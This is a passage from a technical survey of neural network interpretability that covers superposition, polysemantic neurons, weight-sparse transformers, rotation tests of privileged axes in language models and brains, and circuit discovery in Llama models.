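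The theory may also explain why two recordings from rats conflict. Grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced places, shifted towards rewards in one experiment, where rewards had fixed positions during a day. They kept a purely spatial code in the other, which included periods with randomly placed rewards. In simulations of the task, neurons mixed position and reward only when all the rooms had fixed rewards. When some rooms had random rewards, the neurons kept the two separate, even though position and reward were still correlated. The range of combinations of position and reward is therefore enough to explain the difference, but the real experiments may also have differed in other ways.

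### How far this carries over to large networks

The feedforward experiments had at most six variables or categories, and the theorem assumes more neurons than variables, but a language model has to distinguish far more concepts than a layer has neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports proofs that non-negativity and penalties on energy use favour one variable per neuron when there are enough neurons, and that having too few leads to distributed codes.

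Many large networks also allow negative activations. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, never falls below about −0.17, which is close to ReLU's minimum of zero. The gated neurons of Llama models have no lower limit. Without one, the bias can be zero, and a mixed neuron has energy σ²(w₁² + w₂²), the same as the two separate neurons combined. Minimizing energy then doesn't favor the axes over rotated directions.

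The penalties used in large networks are different as well. Developers commonly use weight decay, which penalises large weights, but rarely penalise activations directly. In the proof by Dorrell and colleagues, any code whose variables have orthogonal writing directions minimises the weight penalty, whether or not those directions lie along axes, so the preference for single neurons comes from the activity penalty. If that penalty applies to the sum of the activations instead of their squares, as in a ReLU SAE, mixed and separate codes may incur the same penalty even when every corner is present.

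A more basic problem is that the theorems cover only codes that are linear in the variables. The published version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem did not state this assumption. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, they added the assumption and a counterexample. Take the two uniform variables again and let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four neurons compute

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v).

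Subtracting the second activation from the first gives u, and doing the same with the other pair gives v, so a linear readout can recover both variables. Every neuron mixes e₁ and e₂, yet the code's energy is only 0.67, half that of the best linear code with readout weights of the same size. The energy would also be 0.67 if the opposed pairs of ReLU neurons encoded e₁ and e₂ instead of u and v, so in this example it is the same for mixed and separate neurons.

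The small ReLU networks nevertheless represented their variables in separate neurons, so something in their training encouraged this separation in a way the theorems don't cover. The effect is likely to be strongest in a late ReLU layer with an activity penalty, more neurons than variables and a linear readout. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026), a later paper by Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, gives conditions under which optimal non-negative codes differ only in the order of their neurons. But these results describe optimal codes, and a large network may finish training with a code that is far from optimal.

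## When there are more concepts than neurons

The energy argument for giving each variable its own neuron assumes that the layer has enough neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, they can't each have their own neuron. They can't all have orthogonal directions either, because a space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Some of the features' directions have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* to show when it arises.

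### The toy model

The input to these networks is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the vector wᵢ, which writes feature i into the compressed layer. The network uses the same vector to read the feature back. Training minimises the average of

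I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The weights Iᵢ imitate the fact that some features affect a real network's loss more than others.

A feature can have a dimension to itself, with a vector orthogonal to all the others, or it can share dimensions with other features. Its vector can also shrink to zero, so the network doesn't represent the feature and outputs a constant in its place. When Elhage and colleagues varied feature importance and sparsity in a network with two features and one dimension, the second feature switched abruptly between these three states.

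Without the ReLU, overlapping vectors never improve the network's performance, so the network represents the m most important features at every level of sparsity.

### Five features on a pentagon

Suppose five equally important features have vectors of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. For the other pairs it is cos 144° = −0.809. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five scores are

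1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309.

ReLU removes the negative scores, but the two neighbours still appear slightly active. A bias of −0.309 reduces their scores to zero but also lowers the true signal to 0.691. Lengthening all the vectors to 1.2 and changing the bias to −0.447 restores the signal to 1. This correction is exact only for a feature at full strength; a feature with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

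Errors can be worse when two features are active at once. The vectors of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the vector of feature 2, which lies between them. The network's output then shows feature 2 as active and features 1 and 3 as inactive. If feature 2 can take the value 0.618, no decoder can distinguish this input from one where only feature 2 is active at that value, because both produce the same activation vector.

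Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often such collisions happen. The table below gives the expected total squared error for five independent features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In the opposed pairs, four features lie on two perpendicular lines, with the two on each line pointing in opposite directions. A feature without a vector gets its mean value as output.

| p | Two features with own dimensions, three dropped | Two opposed pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
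|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.75** | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | **0.32** | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | **0.11** |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 | **0.03** |

When features are rare, dropping one causes an error proportional to p, because the error occurs whenever that feature is present, while sharing causes an error proportional to p², because two features must be present together. The trained networks of Elhage and colleagues followed the same order, although their five features differed in importance and took graded values. Two features had their own dimensions when the features were dense. The features formed opposed pairs at 80 per cent sparsity and a pentagon at 90 per cent.

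The compressed layer has no privileged basis, so it can't show what happens to neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons 1,000 times at each sparsity and examined the best run. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity rose, more neurons represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. The evidence is limited because copying an input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and a network with a hidden bias keeps all its neurons in the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect.

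### Reading features that share a dimension

A probe can also underestimate what a layer represents when two features form an opposed pair. Let h = f₁ − f₂, where both features are 0 or 1 and each is present with probability p. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best weighted sum of activations explains only half the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. Half the variance of h comes from f₂, and a weighted sum can't remove it.

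If we count feature 1 as present when h is above 0.5, we get no false alarms and miss it only when feature 2 is also present. For p = 0.01, precision is 1, recall is 0.99 and F1 is 0.995. So a direction can separate a concept almost perfectly under superposition, even though a linear estimate of the concept's strength is poor.

### How many directions fit

In high dimensions, a large number of directions can be nearly orthogonal. For two random directions in m dimensions, the probability that their dot product exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so a set in which no pair exceeds ε must exist as long as

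N ≤ exp(mε²/4).

With m = 768 and ε = 0.309, the overlap between neighbours on the pentagon, this gives more than 90 million directions, and doubling m squares that number.

The number of features active at once is a tighter limit. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036, and the interference from k other features grows roughly with √k. With 10 other features at full strength, the interference is about 0.11. With 200, it is about 0.51, enough to push an absent feature past a cutoff of 0.5. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with k² to read every combination of k active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector can work with a width roughly proportional to k, but a layer that reads its input through one weighted sum per neuron doesn't do this search.

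### Features that occur together

In the table, overlap causes errors only because the features are independent. Suppose instead that "December" and "Christmas" always occur together, and that a network stores both in one dimension with weights of 0.71. When both are present, h is 1.41, and multiplying by 0.71 returns 1 for each word. Half of each word's signal comes from the other word, so the interference is useful and no ReLU is needed. The squared weights add up to 1, while separate dimensions would require 2, so weight decay favours sharing one dimension.

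*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real text. The inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia, and the network had the same form as the toy model. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on December's side.

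Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models, and the idea that features are spread as far apart as possible doesn't explain them. Prieto and colleagues offer a plausible cause, though it may not be the only one. Elhage and colleagues had seen a weaker form of the effect in their networks, which kept correlated features orthogonal when there was room, placed them side by side when there was less, and merged them into one direction when there was very little. Features that rarely occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

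### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Orthogonal features that don't lie along the axes also produce polysemantic neurons. If fur adds (0.71, 0.71) to the activation vector of a two-neuron layer and wheels add (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but a rotation of 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. Prieto and colleagues don't count this case as superposition. Under their definition, a feature is in superposition only if its vector has a non-zero dot product with another feature's vector and some decoder can still recover the feature's value.

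A layer may also mix quantities because its computation requires it. One way to multiply x by y uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

since a few ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight pieces. Each of these neurons follows x + y or x − y. Someone looking for neurons that track x or y would call them polysemantic, although the layer handles only two quantities. A network could also store a memorised table as binary digits, with each neuron holding one digit and none corresponding to an entry.

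Inputs that seem to involve different concepts can also be misleading because they may contain the same word, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out. A neuron that is active for "bank" in articles about rivers and about money may only be responding to the word.

Features can come to share a neuron by chance, even when there are plenty of neurons. Victor Lecomte and colleagues named this "incidental polysemanticity". According to Shi and colleagues, the random starting weights can bias several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there. If each of n features is assigned to one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, and the chance that no two features share a neuron is below 1 per cent. If two features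 settle on the same neuron with opposite signs and rarely occur together, a ReLU decoder can read both, so minimising the loss does little to separate them.

Lecomte and colleagues proved that the mechanism works in simplified models and also observed it in trained networks. Because of it, neurons in a wider layer won't necessarily each respond to fewer features. Whether it counts as superposition depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues' definition excludes it because the layer has more neurons than features, but it meets the first of Prieto and colleagues' conditions because the features' vectors overlap.

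### Computing with shared neurons

The toy model only stores features, but a network must also compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature, which would take two ReLU neurons per feature if no neurons were shared:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

When the inputs were sparse, the network managed with fewer neurons by using each one for several features.

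Kaarel Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 how shared neurons could detect every pair of on-off features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are present. To detect "tiger and grass", the next layer averages the neurons that receive both. If only those two features are present, each of these neurons outputs 1. If a tiger appears with snow instead, only the neurons that also receive "snow" are active. When these make up a tenth of the group, the average is 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from 1. The scheme depends on few features being present at once. Their guarantee is also far from practical, because for a million features a key term in the required width is about 25 billion.

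Computing with features takes a wider layer than storing them. Suppose a network of fixed depth and precision must produce any ordering of n such pair detectors. There are n! orderings, so it takes about n log n bits to specify one. A layer of width m has only m² weights, so m must be at least roughly √(n log n). Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved a bound of this kind in 2024 and found a construction that nearly reaches it. Ignoring constants, computing a million outputs takes a width of about 4,500, while storing a million features takes a width of only about 20 when few are present at once. The bound applies to designs that must handle every ordering, so a network with one fixed task may need less width.

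These proofs show that such networks can exist, but it is harder to show that training produces them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Dan Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that this network did better than one that applied ReLU perfectly to 50 features and ignored the rest. A 2026 follow-up found that the original set-up had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared when this mixture was removed.

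Another follow-up trained the network on the clean target. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. The choice of loss matters because a hundred errors of 0.1 add up to the same squared error as a single error of 1, but to only a hundredth of the fourth-power error. This is good evidence that training can produce shared computation, but large language models use a different loss, so they may not behave the same way.

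### Training superposition away

Superposition creates connections that serve no purpose. On the pentagon, each feature raises its neighbours' scores by 0.309 even though nothing in the task links them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such connections as a central obstacle to explaining a whole network rather than its behaviour on one example. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for the overlapping features after training, or they can train a network that has less superposition.

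In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, including several who worked on the toy models, tried a new activation function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share. These shares are positive, add up to 1, and are larger for larger inputs. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns them into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In this example, a feature that uses one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four loses three quarters. In blinded tests, people could quickly suggest a meaning for 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models.

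But the models performed as well as ordinary ones only when a normalisation step followed SoLU. This step can enlarge small, spread-out activations again, and there were signs that some features had survived in that form. The neurons looked easier to interpret partly because some of the mixing had moved to activations people were less likely to inspect.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the number of non-zero weights instead. Arranging five features as a pentagon across two neurons takes at least nine non-zero weights, while giving each feature its own neuron takes five. The limit therefore discourages features from sharing neurons, provided the layer is wide enough. The team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the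 sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero.

To test whether the sparse model was easier to understand, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it with every other component fixed at its average value. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model.

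One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had 12 components and nine connections. A neuron in the first layer detected quotation marks of either kind, and another had a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind.

Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is stronger evidence that they had understood the circuit than the circuit's small size is.

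Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Some components still served several purposes, especially in harder tasks. They suggest that the models may have been too narrow, or that sharing among a few neurons may be more efficient.

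Later work supports the approach on small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split neurons into more numerous, sparser ones without adding non-zero weights. On logical tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy. Removing superposition therefore doesn't have to hurt performance if the layer can be made wider, but hardware runs dense layers far more efficiently than sparse ones.

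### Is superposition observed or inferred?

The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model and can count them, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model. Critics can therefore fairly object that superposition in language models is an inference. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since rotation, chance and the needs of a computation can also produce them. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Sparse autoencoders find more features than a layer has dimensions, but the researcher chooses how many they can find. The term "feature" is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues had in mind properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably reserve a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

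The best reply comes from the model's output, the one place where we do have a list of features, because each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Tokens are also as sparse as features can be, since only one comes next. If m-dimensional vectors point evenly in all directions, their squared overlap averages 1/m, and the loss caused by interference should fall in proportion to 1/m. Yizhou Liu and colleagues compared open language models of different widths in 2025 and found that the loss fell roughly as m^(−0.91). This is close to the prediction, but Shi and colleagues caution that the match doesn't identify the cause of the improvement. The comparison also provides no evidence about the intermediate layers.

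If a layer represents more concepts as directions than it has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. Some models probably meet this condition in at least one layer, judging by their ability to discuss millions of people, places and facts in dozens of languages. But they may have fewer features than it seems. If Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car neuron detects a single pointed contour, what looked like several features is one. If many polysemantic neurons could be explained this way, there would be less need to assume superposition.

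## Tests of whether neurons carry more than random directions

If each neuron in a layer represents several features, a neuron may be no more informative about any one concept than a random direction. Researchers can test this by randomly rotating the layer's activation vectors and comparing the new coordinates with the original neurons. The rotation keeps every concept equally separable, so it can change only how well single coordinates match concepts.

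### What a random direction can do

Random directions also carry some information about a concept, so comparing neurons with them requires care. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons with uncorrelated, equally variable activations, and one of them correlates perfectly with a concept. After a random rotation, the concept's correlation with a typical coordinate is about 0.036, but the best of the 768 coordinates will have a correlation of about 0.12. If the concept had instead lain along a random direction, the best neuron would also have scored about 0.12 before the rotation, so rotating would have made no difference.

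Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Almost every random direction partly overlaps with these dominant directions, so a concept that correlates with the dominant variation will also correlate well with coordinates in any rotation. A high score for a neuron is therefore weak evidence that neurons carry more than random directions, unless rotated coordinates score clearly lower.

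### An early disagreement

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared neurons in the higher layers of image classifiers with random weighted sums of those neurons. They looked at the images that gave each neuron and each random sum its highest values, and found recognisable themes in both. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual neurons, contains the information about meaning.

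Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a stricter test. They took images in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and measured how well the area where a channel was strongly active overlapped the area with a given label. Their measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area in both / area in either.

IoU ranks matches in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

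A longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), considers two explanations for channels that match a concept: either most directions match some concept, so the channels are nothing special, or such directions are rare and training lines them up with the channels. To test this, the researchers randomly rotated a late layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. The rotated coordinates matched concepts significantly less well. For most concepts, the best channel had a higher IoU than the best rotated coordinate, and the image patches that activated the channel most strongly also fitted the concept better.

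The difference in measures probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a direction gives equal weight to a dog neuron and a grass neuron. Its highest-scoring images show dogs on grass, so someone who looks only at those images would call the direction meaningful. But a high cutoff misses dogs indoors, and a low cutoff includes empty lawns, so the direction has a poor IoU for "dog" either way. Szegedy and colleagues may well have been right that random directions have coherent top images, but this doesn't show that random directions match concepts as well as neurons do.

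Network Dissection can only detect matches with concepts on its list. It also compares channels with random directions, so it does not show whether a direction fitted to "dog" would match that concept better than any channel does.

### Axes that recur across networks and brains

The rotation test doesn't need a list of concepts if it compares two systems with each other. If both have learned the same special axes, their neurons should match one another better than rotated coordinates do. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report such matches in vision and hearing between networks with different architectures and training objectives, between the brains of different people, and between brain systems and artificial networks that process the same sense.

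In the brain, high-level visual areas respond selectively to faces, places and food. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that this could reflect the biological importance of these things, but that can't be the whole explanation for shared axes, because artificial networks have no biological needs. Khosla and colleagues found that the brain's and the networks' own axes keep fewer neurons active, reduce wiring to later stages and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The lower activity fits the theory that mixed neurons use more energy. Robinson (2025) adds that whether specialised, brain-like neurons emerge depends on how a network is trained and not strictly on its architecture.

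A poor match between neurons is harder to interpret, because two networks can share every feature and still arrange them differently. Suppose network A gives each of several uncorrelated features its own neuron, while each neuron in network B mixes n features equally. The best correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is then 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks on 64 features. Each network had at most 32 neurons, and the networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. When they compared how the two networks distributed their shared features, almost no neuron had a match above 0.5. SAE features matched much better than neurons in the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons per network, and almost perfectly in the pair with 32.

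### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three of them were Mamba models, which are not transformers. The team used the residual stream, where the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect special axes unless training introduces them. Their matching score, which Khosla and colleagues devised, works as follows:

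1. Record how the model and a target, such as another model, respond to the same inputs.
2. For each target neuron, use part of the inputs to find the model coordinate with the highest correlation, ignoring its sign.
3. Measure the correlation of that pair on inputs held back from the search.
4. Average the result over all the target neurons.

The researchers then repeated this with randomly rotated coordinates. The held-out inputs matter because searching many coordinates can turn up matches by chance. With 376 sentences, about the number available for the search between models, the best of 768 meaningless coordinates would typically reach a correlation of 0.17.

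The team also matched Pythia-160M with each of the other models. The average score was 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 for random rotations. A second Pythia-160M, trained from different random weights, matched best, at 0.30, but its score fell about as much under rotation as the other models' scores did.

They also used brain activity and linguistic features as targets. The brain activity came from nine people reading the same sentences in a scanner. The linguistic features were whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a phrase names the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "caterpillars, and other gems"), and how people rate words for sensory and emotional qualities.

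| Target | Advantage of the model's own axes over random rotations | Models or pairs with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, first set of sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, second set of sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
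| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

Rotation reduced the brain scores by 17 and 27 per cent, although the absolute differences look small because the scores were only 0.065 and 0.071 to begin with. Noise limits how high such scores can go. Even in the most reliable parts of the scans, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.1.

De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to search for the best rotation, and it scored higher than the models' own axes for every model and every target. The gap was large for the linguistic features, where the best rotation reached 0.78 for grammar and between 0.58 and 0.68 for the others, and smaller for brain activity. Across all the language areas, the scores for the first set of sentences were 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for the models' own axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The models' own axes were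 about a third of the way from random to best. In vision networks and sensory cortex, the existing axes come much closer to the best rotation.

A single rotation worked about as well for all the linguistic features as a separate rotation for each. The test involved only 23 quantities, and these models have at least several hundred dimensions, so there was room to give each quantity its own axis. A layer with more features than dimensions could not give every feature its own axis, so the result doesn't show that all the features in a language model could have one.

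The team then fitted weighted sums that predict each linguistic feature from the activations. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis for the original coordinates than for rotated ones, which means they were concentrated on fewer coordinates. The team had rescaled each coordinate to the same spread, so large differences in scale can't directly explain this.

### When the special axes develop

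To see whether the special axes come from the architecture or from training, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training. The models in a pair differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Before training, the advantage over rotated axes averaged 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it had grown to 0.014, with increases in all five model sizes. Most of the increase came after the models had trained on about 60 billion tokens.

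In the four larger sizes of Pythia, the matching score peaked early, fell and only partly recovered, for both neurons and rotated coordinates. Meanwhile, the gap between the two slowly grew. The neuron axes can therefore become more special during training even when the match between networks is low or falling. This helps to reconcile the growing gap with Brown and colleagues' finding that trained image networks match each other less well than untrained ones.

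A network's early layers may influence which axes it uses. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained image network into a new one and froze them. When they trained the remaining layers from new random weights, the neurons of the two networks matched much better than usual.

### How much a small gap shows

De Varda and colleagues' results are consistent, which is good evidence that residual-stream axes are not arbitrary but little evidence of how useful those axes are. The reported p-value for the comparison between models, 0.0005, is the lowest the test can give for 12 pairs. It means that all 12 differences had the same sign, and it would be the same if each difference were a tenth as large. The pairs are also not fully independent, since they all include the same Pythia model.

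A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in a target neuron, and a correlation of 0.25 for about 6 per cent. Searching the neurons for a linguistic feature in the residual stream works only slightly better than searching random directions, while fitting a direction to the feature works much better.

Outliers could produce part of the gap even if no feature lay along an axis. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation across sentences 20 times that of each of the others. A random rotation spreads this variation, originally confined to one coordinate, over all of them. This raises their typical standard deviation by 23 per cent and lowers their correlations with a concept unrelated to the outlier by about a fifth. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its huge activations had inflated the results, but outliers on other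 tokens may have a similar effect. The axes would then still be special, but because they isolate unwanted variation rather than because they follow concepts.

### Testing neurons by switching them off

A correlation also can't show whether the model uses a neuron. Arora and colleagues tested this for verb forms by changing MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

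They looked for a circuit of neurons that accounts for this difference. Like Gao and colleagues with their sparse models, they tested a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value. This procedure, called mean ablation, removes the information a neuron carries about the particular sentence. Setting the neuron to zero would be simpler but could disrupt later layers if its activation is usually far from zero.

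Let m be the average score difference. Two measures compare the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If m is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. Despite its name, completeness should be close to 0. Both measures are necessary because a model may have backup neurons. A circuit could then do the task alone, with a faithfulness of 1, even though the model does equally well without it.

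### Finding the circuit

The model has about 460,000 MLP neurons, too many to test every combination. Arora and colleagues therefore estimated each neuron's effect and kept those with the largest estimates. Each estimate is the change in the neuron's activation when the subject changes from singular to plural, multiplied by how strongly the score difference depends on that activation.

This dependence can vary as the activation changes. Suppose an activation v affects the score through max(0, v − 1). When v rises from 0 to 2, the score rises by 1. Multiplying the change in v by the slope at v = 2 gives an estimate of 2, and using the slope at v = 0 gives 0. Using the average slope over the whole change, 0.5, gives the correct value of 1. Integrated gradients, the standard method, computes this average, and the team used ten steps.

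The researchers got better results from relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one step. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the sentence being analyzed. For SiLU, it treats the number that multiplies the input as fixed. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the slope for each, since the full slopes would attribute the whole product to each factor. The researchers used the linear version only to choose neurons, and measured faithfulness and completeness by running the original model on held-out sentences.

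With integrated gradients, MLP activations had a hundredfold advantage over MLP outputs, but their circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as SAE features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

A factor of 100 is a much larger difference than that between 0.27 and 0.25. The contrast makes sense, since the architecture gives MLP activations a privileged basis but not MLP outputs. But the matrix that turns activations into outputs also reduces 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of axes. It would be cleaner to rotate the MLP activations and look for equally small circuits among the rotated coordinates.

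### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues had traced how another language model answers this question, using learned features instead of neurons. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues used automatically generated descriptions of what activates each neuron to pick 23 and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories.

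The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a constant. For every group except "state", this could change the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model give the state instead of the capital as its top answer to most of a set of 50 such questions.

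This is strong evidence that the model first works out the state and then uses it to find the capital, and that individual neurons matter for the second step. The labels are less certain, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand from 257 and picked one strength for each group, from −4 to 4 times its normal activation. Some neurons also fit their labels loosely. The "Dallas" group includes one that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un".

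### Whether the same neurons recur

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined two further properties of circuits. A circuit is consistent if the same parts of the model matter across examples of a task, and specific if it matters more for that task than for others. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10 per cent of neurons by estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the neurons selected in at least half of the examples. They did the same with attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

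Consistency measures how much of each example's selection belonged to the task's circuit. Specificity is the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit. The table gives both measures for the paper's version of integrated gradients and for RelP.

| | Large components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
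| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, while circuits of large components were consistent but not specific. One exception was a task about which of two named people receives something, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. SAE features are not an obvious solution, since in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

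The low consistency is compatible with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found. The models Li and Subramani studied have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so the top 10 per cent is at least 22,900 neurons, and 3.9 per cent of those is about 900, which could include a shared core of 200. Many of the other selected neurons may have had only slight effects, and their ranks could change from one example to the next. But consistency stayed far below that of large components even when Li and Subramani selected only the top 1 per cent.

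The tasks also differ. The sentences about athletes and managers come from a few templates, and all of them require the model to track whether a noun is singular or plural. Different science questions require different facts, so they should depend on different neurons. For the same reason, the "Texas" neurons should matter for a question about Dallas but not for one about Chicago.

A more serious problem is that the two methods of estimating effects often selected different neurons. For the same task, their circuits shared only 16 per cent of the neurons that appeared in either. The 200 neurons in a faithful circuit may therefore be one of several sets that would work, so finding them doesn't prove that the task depends on those particular neurons.

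A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic. Suppose a neuron is active for plural subjects and for computer code. The test sentences about athletes and managers contain no code, so the neuron works as a plural detector there, and the circuit's faithfulness and completeness are the same as if the neuron responded only to plural subjects. Finding its response to code requires testing it on text from outside the task. De Varda and colleagues similarly note that a neuron in a rotation test can follow a feature better than a random direction does and still respond to other features.

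## From a neuron's activations to a description

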